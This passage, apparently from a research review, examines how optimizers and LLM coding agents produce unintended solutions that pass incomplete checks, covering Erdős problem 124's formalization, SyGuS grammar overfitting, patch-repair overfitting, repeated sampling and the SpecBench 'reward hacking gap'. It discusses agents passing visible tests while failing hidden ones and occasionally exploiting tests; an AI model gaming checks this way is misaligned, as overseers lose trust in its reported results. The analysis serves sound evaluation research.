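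The difficulty depends on whether $d^0 = 1$ counts as a power. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li excluded it in 1996 and required that the bases have no common factor. They needed that condition because positive powers of even bases can only add up to even numbers. In two 1997 problem collections, Erdős asked the question again without the condition. Either he now meant to allow 1, which makes the condition unnecessary, or he left something out.

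If 1 is allowed, the proof is short. The available powers in ascending order, for 3, 4 and 7, are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. By Brown's criterion, such a list can produce every positive integer if each term is at most one more than the sum of the terms before it. For any term $x$, the powers of $d$ smaller than $x$ add up to at least $(x-1)/(d-1)$. Summed over all the bases, these amounts come to at least $x - 1$, so the criterion holds. This argument fails without the 1s.

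Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, proved the version that allows 1. Alexeev, who ran it, believed that the Lean statement was "a faithful formalization of (a strengthening of) the conjecture" on the website that collects Erdős's problems, according to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. On the morning of 30 November, Nguyễn (2025) shared the news on the Lean community's chat server, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. Within an hour, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the statement was right. About three hours after the first message, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, replied that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked, but that this question was the easier of two versions. The proof did not appear to apply to the other version, from 1996.

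Bloom also considered whether Erdős had meant the harder version in 1997 and miswrote it, but called this "pure speculation". He noted as weak evidence against it that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, so its authors may have overlooked it. That evening, another participant thought it reasonable to guess that someone had written the statement down wrong.

The following year, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) presents the guess as fact, stating that Aristotle exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős intended and calling the statement a misformalization. Bloom's account supports a narrower claim, that Aristotle proved a version Erdős had asked in print and left the 1996 version open. We don't know which version Erdős had in mind in 1997.

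An easy proof is some evidence that Erdős meant something harder, and Fischhoff accepts that people can legitimately learn from an outcome. But Bloom had put the 1997 question on his website without, by his own account, trying to solve it, and there is no record of what he or anyone else would have ruled about the 1s before the proof appeared. The label therefore depends on which rule one adopts:

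| Rule | Label for Aristotle's proof |
|---|---|
| Accept whatever Lean verifies | intended |
| The requirement is the 1997 question, with 1 allowed | intended |
| The requirement is the 1996 question | unintended |
| The requirement is whatever Erdős had in mind in 1997 | undetermined |
| A proof this easy cannot be what he wanted | unintended |

Either the second or the third rule would have worked if someone had chosen it in advance. The last rule relies on hindsight because it uses the solution to decide what the question was. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a Lean file in a public collection of conjectures, now states the two versions as separate theorems and credits the easier one to Alexeev and Aristotle. Anyone attempting the problem now has to say which version they are proving.

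### Correcting for reviewer error

The seeded solutions make it possible to adjust the measured share for reviewers' mistakes. Let the sensitivity, $Se$, be the fraction of unintended solutions that reviewers flag, and the specificity, $Sp$, the fraction of intended solutions that they leave unflagged. If the true unintended share is $s$, the fraction flagged is

$$f = Se \cdot s + (1 - Sp)(1 - s).$$

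Solving for $s$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$s = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Suppose reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flag 10% of solutions as unintended. The corrected share of unintended solutions is $0.05/0.85 = 5.9\%$, so almost half of the flags are mistakes.

The correction matters even more when the reviewer is a language model. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested several models on 92 mathematics problems, each with an English statement and a Lean translation. For each problem, the models had to decide whether each of six types of error was present, which makes 552 decisions. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had a recall (or sensitivity) of 0.91, a precision (the fraction of flags that are right) of 0.24 and an accuracy of 54.6%.

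These three figures are enough to estimate the specificity. Let $\pi$ be the fraction of decisions that contained an error. GPT-5.2 correctly flagged $0.91\pi$ and missed $0.09\pi$. Its flags came to $0.91\pi/0.24 = 3.79\pi$, of which $2.88\pi$ were false. Its mistakes therefore total $2.97\pi$, which must equal $1 - 0.546 = 0.454$. This means $\pi$ is about 15%, GPT-5.2 flagged about 58% of the items, and its specificity was about 0.48. These estimates are approximate, because the same calculation for the other models gives values of $\pi$ between 15% and 17%, when $\pi$ should be the same for all models since they saw the same items. A reviewer that never flagged anything would have been right about 85% of the time, so accuracy is a poor way to choose a reviewer.

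With this specificity, GPT-5.2 would flag 52% of solutions even if none were unintended. If the true share of unintended solutions rose from 2% to 4%, the flagged share would rise only from 52.8% to 53.6%. The formula can correct for this compression, but it also multiplies random error by $1/0.39$, or about 2.6. If the true share were 2%, an estimate from 1,000 independent solutions would have a margin of error of about ±0.9 percentage points with perfect labels and about ±8 with corrected labels from GPT-5.2. Matching the precision of perfect labels would take about 84 times as many solutions.

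Those margins assume that the error rates are known exactly. If GPT-5.2 flags 53% of solutions, a specificity of 0.47 implies a share of zero, 0.48 implies 2.6%, and 0.50 implies 7.3%. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using models only as a first screen, with humans making the final decision. Experimenters who follow this advice should also give reviewers a random sample of unflagged solutions, without saying which solutions were flagged. The sample is needed to estimate how many faulty solutions the screen missed, and reviewers who know that the model flagged a solution will expect to find a fault.

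Applying the error rates from this test to a different experiment would be risky. Ammanamanchi and colleagues assembled the 92 problems from cases where they already had labels, such as community reports and corrected versions of benchmarks, and they state that the set does not estimate how common errors are. Precision depends on that frequency, so with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would fall from 0.24 to about 0.03 if only 2% of items were faulty.

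Sensitivity and specificity can change too. GPT-5.2's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.54 for wrong definitions but 0.15 for errors in translating the logic of a problem, so a set with more logical errors would probably give a different sensitivity. People had already noticed the faults in the test, whereas a strong optimizer may find gaps that people overlooked. If a reviewer misses more of these gaps as the dose rises, the measured share can stay level while the true share increases.

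Ospanov and colleagues report a case in which a reviewer's errors changed with the number of attempts. When Kimina had one attempt at each test problem, a language-model judge put its rate of correct translations at 58.6%, and human reviewers put it at 88.1%. With 128 attempts, the judge put the rate at 98.4% and the humans at 90.6%. The rate therefore rose by about 40 points according to the judge but only 2.5 according to the humans. A likely reason is that each additional attempt gave the judge another chance to accept a wrong translation. Correcting the 128-attempt result with the single-attempt error rates would have made it less accurate, so each dose needs its own seeded solutions and its own estimates of $Se$ and $Sp$.

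## What happens when the space of candidate programs grows

Adding an operator to the language in which an optimizer writes its programs enlarges the candidate space without changing the search method. Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) did this in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, using a formal verifier to check candidates. Long and Rinard (2016) did something similar with test suites in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*. In both studies, the tools became less successful when the space grew beyond a certain point. They ran out of time when a verifier checked the candidates, and with tests they also returned more wrong programs.

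### Grammars and counterexamples

In syntax-guided synthesis (SyGuS), the optimizer receives a logical specification and a grammar that defines the expressions it may use. Suppose the task is to write a function $f$ that returns the larger of two non-negative integers. The specification has three clauses: $f(x,y) \ge x$, $f(x,y) \ge y$, and $f(x,y)$ equals $x$ or $y$. A small grammar might allow only $x$, $y$ and expressions of the form "if $a \le b$ then $c$ else $d$".

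Many SyGuS tools use counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a loop between a learner and a verifier:

1. The learner proposes a program that gives a right answer on every input collected so far. At the start there are none, so any program will do.
2. The verifier tries to prove that the program meets the specification on all inputs. If it succeeds, the search ends.
3. If the program is wrong, the verifier returns a counterexample, which is an input on which the program violates the specification.
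4. The learner adds the counterexample to its collection and starts another round.

A learner that tries short programs first might begin with $x$. The verifier returns the input (0, 1), on which the program gives 0 instead of 1. The learner then proposes $y$, and the verifier returns (1, 0). Neither variable works on both inputs, so the learner tries "if $x \le y$ then $y$ else $x$", which the verifier accepts in the third round.

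When + is added to the grammar, the first two rounds are the same, but the learner then proposes $x+y$, which is shorter than the conditional and gives the right answer on both collected inputs. The verifier returns (1, 1), where the sum is 2, and the learner arrives at the same conditional one round later than before. Padhi and colleagues call this overfitting, after the problem in machine learning, because $x+y$ fits the examples but does not meet the specification.

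### Five tools and six grammars

Padhi and colleagues tested five SyGuS tools on 180 tasks. The goal of each task is to find a loop invariant strong enough to prove an assertion about a small program. They ran every tool on every task with each of six grammars, for up to 30 minutes per run. Each successive grammar keeps the operators of the one before it and adds more. The full list of rules is in Padhi (2020), *Data-Driven Learning of Invariants and Specifications*. The last two columns show how one tool, LoopInvGen, did on a single task, fib_19.

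| Grammar | Operators added | Time on fib_19 | Rounds on fib_19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalities | = | no solution | – |
| Intervals | <, ≤, >, ≥ | 0.32 s | 19 |
| Octagons | +, − | 2.49 s | 57 |
| Polyhedra | multiplication by a constant | 2.48 s | 57 |
| Polynomials | multiplication of variables | 55.3 s | 76 |
| Peano | integer division and remainder | 68.0 s | 88 |

As the grammar grew, the number of failed tasks first fell, because some invariants need the richer operators, and then rose. Every tool started failing on tasks that it had solved with a smaller grammar, even though the larger grammar still contained the invariants it had found. CVC4 failed on 21 such tasks once it could multiply by constants. It had solved 18 of them with Intervals, 10 with Octagons and 4 with Equalities. LoopInvGen failed on 10 such tasks once it could multiply variables.

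A larger grammar takes longer to search even if the learner never overfits. To separate the two effects, Padhi and colleagues recorded the number of CEGIS rounds that LoopInvGen used and compared successful runs on the same task with different grammars. The run with the larger grammar was slower in 65% of pairs. Among these slower runs, 67% took the same number of rounds as the run with the smaller grammar, so the larger search space was the likely cause of the slowdown. Another 27% took more rounds, which suggests overfitting, and the remaining 6% took fewer.

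They also report that 79% of the runs that needed more rounds were slower, but so were 65% of all pairs. These percentages imply that about 61% of the runs without extra rounds were slower too. Overfitting therefore seems to slow the search, but less than the size of the space does, at least in LoopInvGen. The comparison leaves out runs that timed out, since nobody knows how many rounds they would have needed, so it explains slowdowns better than outright failures.

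The fib_19 task is an example of overfitting. The program starts with $x = 0$ and $y = m$, where $m$ is between 0 and $n$. It counts $x$ up to $n$, adding 1 to $y$ whenever the new $x$ exceeds $m$. The assertion is that $y$ ends up equal to $n$. LoopInvGen found the same invariant with both Polyhedra and Peano. It amounts to "$y$ is the larger of $x$ and $m$, and is at most $n$", which can be written using only comparisons. Multiplication and division were therefore unnecessary, but they led LoopInvGen to try irrelevant expressions. In round 16 with Peano, for example, it produced an intermediate expression containing the condition $y(m-1) = m$, which has no evident connection to the loop.

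### Overfitting as a count

Padhi and colleagues define the potential for overfitting as the number of expressions in the grammar that fit a set of examples but fail the specification. In the task of finding the larger of two integers, with the examples (0, 1) and (1, 0), adding + to the grammar raises the potential from 0 to 2, because $x+y$ and $y+x$ both fit the examples. This count includes only expressions no longer than the correct conditional.

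This number cannot fall when the grammar grows, because the larger grammar contains every expression in the smaller one. The number of correct expressions cannot fall either. Whether a learner becomes more likely to pick a wrong program depends on both numbers and on the order in which it tries expressions.

Padhi and colleagues also prove "no-free-lunch" theorems, which concern the number of counterexamples a learner needs. Let $X$ be a finite set of inputs, $Y$ a finite set of outputs, and $m$ a number smaller than the number of inputs. Suppose the grammar can express more than

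$$\sum_{i=0}^{m} \frac{|X|!\,|Y|^i}{(|X|-i)!}$$

different functions. Then for every learner there is a solvable task that it cannot solve with $m$ counterexamples, although some other learner can.

The proof is a counting argument. The learner is deterministic, so the counterexamples it has seen determine its next proposal. The sum is the number of possible sequences of at most $m$ counterexamples, which limits how many different programs the learner can propose. If the grammar expresses more functions than that, the learner never proposes at least one of them, and the hard task is to find that function. A different learner that tries that function first solves the task immediately.

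For example, a function of two true-or-false inputs has four possible inputs and two possible outputs. With at most one counterexample, a learner has one first proposal and one reply to each of the $4 \times 2$ possible counterexamples, or 9 possible proposals in all. If the grammar can express 10 or more of the 16 such functions, there is at least one that the learner can never propose.

The version of the theorem for infinitely many inputs requires a grammar that expresses uncountably many functions. An ordinary grammar builds finite expressions from a countable set of symbols, so it can express only countably many. The theorem therefore does not cover the six arithmetic grammars when the integers are unbounded, and the evidence that overfitting slows real tools comes from the experiments.

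### Searching several grammars at once

A tool can avoid some of these failures by trying the smaller grammars as well. Padhi and colleagues first ran copies of each tool in parallel, one for each grammar up to the largest allowed, and took the first solution found. With this method, failures tended to decrease as the largest grammar grew. But six grammars require six copies, which can use up to six times the computation of one.

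Their second method, hybrid enumeration, interleaves the grammars in a single search and never builds the same expression twice. It orders the work, smallest first, by a rough estimate of how many expressions a grammar has at a given length, calculated as the number of symbols in the grammar raised to the power of the length. A grammar with 5 symbols has an estimated 125 expressions of length 3, while one with 10 symbols has an estimated 100 of length 2. The search therefore covers short expressions with rich operators before longer ones with simple operators.

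With hybrid enumeration, LoopInvGen's total running time stayed within about 4% of the original's at the median for every grammar. The version of LoopInvGen that won a 2018 synthesis competition solved 115 of the competition's tasks in 2,191 seconds. LoopInvGen with hybrid enumeration solved 117 in 429 seconds, including two that no entrant had solved.

### When an overfitted candidate becomes an unintended solution

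The verifier rejected every overfitted candidate in these experiments, so none was an unintended solution. Overfitting led to extra rounds and sometimes a timeout. An accepted invariant does everything the task requires, since its only purpose is to prove the assertion. The share of unintended solutions was therefore zero with every grammar, regardless of how many tasks the tools failed.

The outcome changes if the final check is incomplete. Suppose the author of the earlier specification forgets the third clause, which requires the output to equal $x$ or $y$. For non-negative integers, $x+y$ is always at least as large as both inputs, so the verifier accepts it. A learner that tries short programs first then returns:

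| Final check | Grammar without + | Grammar with + |
|---|---|---|
| Full specification | the larger integer, in round 3 | the larger integer, in round 4 |
| Third clause missing | the larger integer, in round 3 | $x+y$, in round 3 |
| Tests on (0, 1) and (1, 0) only | the larger integer | $x+y$ |

The extra operator adds one round when the search uses the full specification. With either incomplete check, adding the operator changes the result from an intended solution to an unintended one. The gap in the check was already there, but it had no visible effect with the smaller grammar.

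Hybrid enumeration would not help here, because the search would still reach $x+y$ first. The grammar with + has five symbols, so $x+y$ has an estimate of $5^3 = 125$, while the conditional has an estimate of $4^6 = 4{,}096$ in the smaller grammar. A method that reduces the time lost to overfitting doesn't necessarily protect against a gap in the specification.

Padhi and colleagues exclude tools whose whole specification is a list of examples, since any program that fits the list is then a valid solution. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) studied a closely related case in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, using SyGuS engines, including CVC4, to repair small faulty programs. The repair tool derived a logical specification from test runs, the engine found an expression that satisfied it, and the tool accepted the patch if the program passed the whole test suite. A second,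 independent suite showed that some accepted patches did not generalize, so an engine of the same kind can return an overfitted candidate in this setting.

### Repairing programs against a test suite

Long and Rinard measured how accepted patches change as the space of candidate patches grows. They tested two repair systems, SPR and Prophet, on 69 real defects in eight open-source programs, including the PHP interpreter. Both systems modify a program's statements and accept a patch if it passes every test. They search the same patches, but SPR orders them by hand-written rules and Prophet by a statistical model trained on human-written patches.

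Long and Rinard built 16 search spaces for each defect. The systems could modify the 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 most suspicious statements, with or without each of two extensions. One extension allowed richer conditions, such as $a < b$, where the baseline could only test whether a value equals a constant. The other allowed richer replacement expressions, such as sums. For 24 defects, at least one space contained a correct patch, and they ran both systems on these defects for up to 12 hours per space.

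The researchers labeled each patch by comparing it with the developers' fix. They acknowledge that correctness can be hard to judge in general, but report that the correct patches here were all small and all matched the developers' fixes. This comparison leaves less room for hindsight than judging patches without a reference would.

Correct patches were rare, with at most four for any defect in any space. Incorrect patches that passed the tests were about ten times as common as correct ones for PHP, and a hundred to a thousand times as common for the other programs. In the baseline space (200 statements, no extensions), Prophet found 285 passing patches for the PHP defects, of which 18 were correct. For the other programs it found 2,564, of which 7 were correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to the test suites. PHP has 8,471 tests, and no other program has more than 773.

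A user who takes the first accepted patch does much better than these ratios suggest. Prophet's first accepted patch in the baseline space was correct for 15 of the 22 defects for which it found any, because Prophet tries likely patches early. Outside PHP, a developer who reviewed up to ten patches per defect in Prophet's order would find a correct one for 5 defects, compared with about 2 in random order. The formula for independent draws, in which the first accepted solution is a random one, does not apply to a search that ranks its candidates.

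The following totals for the 24 defects combine Long and Rinard's results for PHP with those for the other programs. The unintended shares are for first accepted patches.

| Search space | Defects with a correct patch in the space | Prophet: first patch correct | Prophet: first patch wrong | Prophet: no patch in 12 hours | Unintended share, Prophet | Unintended share, SPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
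| 100 statements | 16 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 37% | 53% |
| 200 statements (baseline) | 19 | 15 | 7 | 2 | 32% | 48% |
| 200, richer replacements | 20 | 15 | 7 | 2 | 32% | 48% |
| 200, richer conditions | 19 | 11 | 11 | 2 | 50% | 48% |
| 2,000 statements | 20 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 39% | 56% |
| 2,000, both extensions | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 | 65% | 56% |

From the baseline to the largest space, the number of defects with a correct patch available rose from 19 to 24, but the number that Prophet repaired correctly on its first accepted patch fell from 15 to 6, and SPR's fell from 11 to 7. A wrong patch came first for 4 of the defects that had a correct patch in the baseline space, and for 11 in the largest space.

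The table also shows that the effect depends on how the space is enlarged. With 2,000 statements instead of 200, Prophet produced four fewer correct repairs and ran out of time on four more defects. Richer conditions also led to four fewer correct repairs, but timeouts stayed at two and wrong first patches rose from 7 to 11. Richer replacements did not change the results.

Long and Rinard measure the size of the search space by counting patch templates, each of which can produce many concrete patches. Richer replacements increased the number of templates by 14% outside PHP. Richer conditions did not increase the number of templates, but they roughly quadrupled the number of accepted patches outside PHP, from 2,564 to 10,968. The size of the space would not have predicted that increase. An experiment that varies the candidate space should therefore report which operators it added and how many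 accepted candidates they produced, as well as the total size.

The search order also matters, since SPR's share stayed at 48% with richer conditions. SPR's ranking was already worse, so it had fewer correct repairs to lose.

Detecting a rise from 32% to 65% takes about 32 accepted patches per arm by the earlier formula for independent solutions, but Prophet returned only 22 and 17. Using the same defects in both arms helps, but more than half of them come from one program with one test suite. The shares are also too low as estimates for the whole benchmark, because no space contained a correct patch for the other 45 defects, so any patch accepted for them would have been wrong.

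### The two studies as dose-response designs

Both studies enlarge the candidate space while holding the tasks, tools and time limit fixed. The spaces are nested, so each larger space keeps every solution from the smaller ones. In both studies, the best results came from a space of moderate size. A space that is too small may contain no solution, and the tool may not reach one if the space is too large.

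The two studies differ in their final check, so a failure means something different in each. Padhi and colleagues' results show that richer grammars contain more candidates that pass a partial check, but not that they produce more unintended solutions. In Long and Rinard's study, a partial check was the only check, and Prophet's share of unintended solutions doubled between the baseline and the largest space. It would be reasonable to expect a rise with a formal verifier that is missing a clause too, but neither study tested that, and the size of the rise could be quite different.

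Work that changes the grammar under a formal specification has often aimed to speed up synthesis. *Grammar Filtering For Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2020) does this by shrinking the grammar. Removing parts of the grammar by hand from competition tasks made synthesis much faster, and the paper uses a neural network to choose which parts to remove. It warns that removing too much can leave no solution.

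Measuring unintended solutions this way would require tasks that ask for whole functions, because any accepted invariant is good enough. An experimenter could write a full specification for each function, delete one clause to make a weaker version, and run the same tools with nested grammars against both. They could then check programs accepted under the weaker specification against the full one. The runs against the full specification would also show how many tasks go unsolved with a larger grammar only because the search takes longer. A second, longer time limit would help to distinguish intended solutions that the tool had not yet reached from those that an unintended program had displaced.

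## What happens when the same model searches longer

An optimizer can also search longer in the same candidate space, by drawing more candidates or revising one candidate over more steps. In studies of both methods, longer searches still returned unintended solutions, often in a larger proportion. These studies used a test suite, a speed measurement or an answer key as the verifier, and none used a formal verifier.

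### More draws against a fixed set of tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect of repeated sampling on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same problems, as the reference check. They used at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model. The paper first appeared in November 2024, so the models, which include GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Code Llama, are several generations old.

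The extended suites also had faults. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 14 HumanEval tasks and 29 MBPP tasks because some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. They dropped another 28 MBPP tasks because every accepted program from every model failed the extended tests, mainly due to a bug in how the suite compared large numbers. This left 150 HumanEval tasks and 321 MBPP tasks. Dropping the 28 was cautious, since any of them with a genuine gap in its original tests would have had an unintended share of 100%.

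One of the wrong programs, written by Code Llama 7B, was supposed to sort number words such as "three one five". It goes through the ten number words in order and prints each one that occurs in the input, so a word that occurs twice in the input appears only once in the output. The program passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, much as a program in the earlier sorting example can pass a specification that lacks the permutation clause. In a random sample of ten wrong programs, Stroebl and colleagues found logical errors like this one, unhandled edge cases and code that was too slow.

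The proportion of accepted programs that were wrong grew with the number of draws. It rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradually for the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their fitted model of easy and hard tasks shows how large such a rise can be. The following values are calculated from the parameters fitted for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval and are not measured rates.

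| Draws allowed | Tasks with an accepted program | Correct | Wrong | Unintended share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| 2 | 82% | 64% | 17% | 21% |
| 3 | 88% | 67% | 21% | 24% |
| 5 | 95% | 70% | 25% | 27% |
| 10 | 99% | 71% | 28% | 28% |
| unlimited | 100% | 72% | 28% | 28% |

The share on each kind of task is the same in every row, so the overall rise is the mixed-task effect described earlier. The fitted model is a simplification, since it has only two levels of difficulty and assumes that the tests reject 75% of wrong programs at both. But the measured difficulties clustered at the two extremes, so two levels are a reasonable approximation.

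### When more draws stop paying

An ordinary pass@k curve can only rise, because it gives a wrong solution the same value as no solution. Stroebl and colleagues also calculated curves that penalize wrong solutions. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost $C$ points, and a task with no accepted program scored zero. With $C = 4$, the best number of draws was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a large enough $C$, the best number was zero. The scores included no penalty for computation, so the limit comes entirely from the wrong programs.

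The table above shows why the best number of draws is so low. Allowing a second draw adds about 8.5 correct programs and 6.1 wrong ones per 100 tasks, while a third adds 2.8 correct and 3.9 wrong. If a wrong program loses as many points as a correct one gains, the score is highest with two draws. By then nearly all the unsolved tasks are hard ones, on which the model produces about three correct programs for every five wrong ones that pass, so further draws lower the score whenever $C$ is above about 0.6.

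The best number of draws depends heavily on $C$, which Stroebl and colleagues do not estimate for any real use. $C$ might be well below 1 for someone who reviews each program before using it, and far above 10 for someone who deploys security software unreviewed. For the models whose share rose slowly, the best number was much higher when $C$ was low.

Wrong programs that pass the tests also limit what a weak model can achieve by sampling. In the fitted model, Llama 3.1 8B eventually gets a program past the original tests on every task, but only 72% of these programs are correct. A model that is right more than 72% of the time on its first draw would therefore do better than Llama 3.1 8B, even if Llama had an unlimited sampling budget. Stroebl and colleagues found that, for this reason, several models could not match a single draw from GPT-4o, however many programs they sampled. Using the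 original tests as both verifier and benchmark would have hidden this limit, because the weak model would appear to reach 100%.

On both benchmarks, weaker models had a higher share of unintended solutions among their accepted programs. The relationship was close to a straight line across several model families, and it was more pronounced on tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct. The weakest models are harder to place on this line. Even with 1,000 draws per task, Command Light had no accepted program on a substantial fraction of HumanEval tasks.

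When the prompt asked for a particular naming style, comments or short lines, wrong programs that passed the tests broke these rules more often than correct programs did. This would be expected if the wrong programs were mostly careless work rather than clever exploits.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A similar problem arises when the verifier is an answer key. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied solutions that reach the correct final answer through invalid reasoning. These solutions are unintended if the task requires a valid derivation. The researchers took up to 256 samples per problem from Llama 3 models and the math-specialized Qwen2.5-Math models. Language models, including GPT-4o, were poor at detecting faulty reasoning, so people checked the solutions step by step.

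In one case, Llama 3.1 70B answered a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in seven steps with headings such as "Derive a formula for the sum of intersection sizes". None of the steps contained a calculation, but the response ended with the correct answer, 245.

Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples, whether measured with the answer key or by human checkers. But the answer key gave a higher figure at every sample size, so more sampling did not eliminate the gap. Faulty reasoning was more common on harder benchmarks. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower rate of faulty reasoning than Llama 3.1 70B, so model size alone was a poor guide. Wang and colleagues did not test models that produce long chains of reasoning, and such models might behave differently.

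Pass@N and Best-of-N are two ways of using the samples. Pass@N counts a problem as solved if any of $N$ samples has the right answer. Best-of-N has a second model score each solution and keeps the highest-scoring one. Pass@N solved many more AIME problems than Best-of-N according to the answer key, but a much larger proportion of its solutions had faulty reasoning.

Guessing helps explain this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked numbers at random 256 times would hit the right answer at least once on 23% of problems. Real guesses are not uniform, and a model that could rule out most values would do better. Results like those of Brown and colleagues therefore call for caution. They found that Pythia-160M, a very small language model, went from solving 0.27% of problems in the MATH dataset to 57% with 10,000 samples, but the 57% counts correct final answers,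 some of which may well be lucky.

### More steps on larger programs

Zhao and colleagues studied searches that revise a program step by step. Their benchmark, SpecBench, has 30 tasks, from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). On average, a task has 59 visible tests, which check one feature at a time, and 93 hidden tests, which combine features. For a database, the visible tests separately cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The agent also receives a written specification that requires these combinations to work.

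They ran about 2,000 searches with three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with several other models. Each agent worked inside one of the three search loops described earlier: Linear (a single line of revisions), Autoresearch (the same, but keeping the best version), and AIDE (a tree).

Most searches ended with nearly perfect visible scores, but the hidden scores varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores, averaged over the middle half of runs, stayed above zero at every step for all three agents. Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps than OpenCode, but their gaps grew late in the search. The 90th-percentile gap stayed high throughout and often rose.

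No search loop was reliably better than the others. The typical gap rose late in the search under AIDE and Linear and was flatter under Autoresearch. But Codex had its largest gap under Autoresearch, and OpenCode had its largest under AIDE. Claude Code's gap was about 43 to 48 points under all three loops. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the choice of loop matters less than the model's capability.

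The gap can grow even as the programs improve. It cannot exceed the visible score, so it has little room to grow early on, when most tests fail. Suppose one version passes 40% of the visible tests and 30% of the hidden ones, and a later version passes 100% and 75%. The gap has grown from 10 points to 25, although the later program is much better. On the C compiler task, some programs had a gap of zero because they did not work at all. A plot of the gap against search steps therefore needs a plot of the hidden score beside it.

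In an earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible measure was the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden one was the speed of training a whole model with it. The proportion of tasks with a visible improvement but no hidden one rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

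Some of these cases may be good kernels. If a kernel takes 1% of training time, doubling its speed saves only 0.5%, which could easily be lost in measurement noise. The results also vary considerably. In one variant, the agent sometimes stopped to check its own search for exploits. Over full runs, the rate was 78.5% without these checks, 81.6% with a 10% chance of a check after each step, 61.5% with a 15% chance, and 79.9% with a 20% chance. There is no obvious reason why only the middle setting would help, so differences of nearly 20 points may be partly noise. The 31-point rise between 10 and 100 steps is larger, but not overwhelmingly.

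### Task size, model capability and test coverage

Larger SpecBench tasks tended to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size leaves most of the variation unexplained ($R^2$ = 0.21), and the 2,000 runs cover only 30 tasks, so the evidence for this slope is closer to 30 observations than to 2,000. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000.

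Code size is a property of the task, not the optimizer, but it matters here because large programs take many steps to write. If a team extends its searches to attempt larger programs, the gap could grow even if the extra steps did no harm.

More capable models, as roughly measured by MMLU scores, had smaller gaps, though even the strongest models had one. Their visible scores were about the same as those of weaker models, so the difference came almost entirely from the hidden tests. This agrees with what Stroebl and colleagues found on much shorter programs. However, the coding agent changed along with the model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of model capability.

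Zhao and colleagues also made the visible tests more complete by adding tests of combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task, but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others. They suggest that better tests help when an agent can write the right program but has had no signal to do so, and can widen the gap when the combinations are hard to implement.

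### Honest bugs and deliberate exploits

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between visible and hidden test scores the "reward hacking gap". The main objection to this name is that the gap includes ordinary bugs as well as gaming of the tests. Making features work together is harder than making each one work alone, so an agent that had never seen the visible tests would probably still do better on them than on the hidden ones.

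Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare, which supports the objection. More often, an agent had written separate pieces of code that did not share information. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate.

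SpecBench also tested a C compiler that Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision in a separate project, without using SpecBench's tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. It handled valid programs well but failed to reject many invalid ones, such as a program that declares the same variable twice. Its development test suite contained only valid programs. A gap of this size can therefore appear without any optimization against the visible tests. Agents that did optimize against them, using AIDE, had a median gap of 55 points, so that optimization may have contributed to the difference. But those agents also had far less time and help, which could explain it too.

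Honest bugs belong in the unintended share because it does not depend on intent, but they should not count as evidence that a longer search gets better at exploiting tests. To measure exploitation, an experimenter could have the same agent write programs from the specification alone and score them on both test suites. The gap between the two scores would be the baseline, and only the excess over it could come from optimizing against the visible tests.

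### The missing experiment with a formal verifier

Stroebl and colleagues classify proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers, which never accept a wrong solution, and list eight earlier papers that used them this way. The classification is reasonable if a solution only has to prove the stated theorem, but it leaves out the possibility that the statement itself is wrong, as in the sorting specification with a missing clause. An experimenter who treats the checker as an oracle has no reason to label accepted proofs as intended or unintended, so they can't measure how the unintended share changes.

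The two large experiments described earlier cannot show whether the share of unintended solutions rises or falls with a longer search, and neither can the study by Kim and colleagues. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem in Lean, but counted a problem as solved whenever the checker accepted a proof. Bursuc and colleagues inspected some of the accepted programs for weak specifications, but fixed the limit at five attempts per task, or ten on one difficult set. The study by Kim and colleagues has both attempt counts and labels, but nobody assigned the counts.

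In theorem proving, sampling more proofs of a fixed statement cannot change whether the statement matches what its author meant. If the checker works correctly, the accepted proofs of that statement are either all intended or all unintended. A longer search can then change the share of unintended solutions only by proving more statements, and the share could rise or fall.

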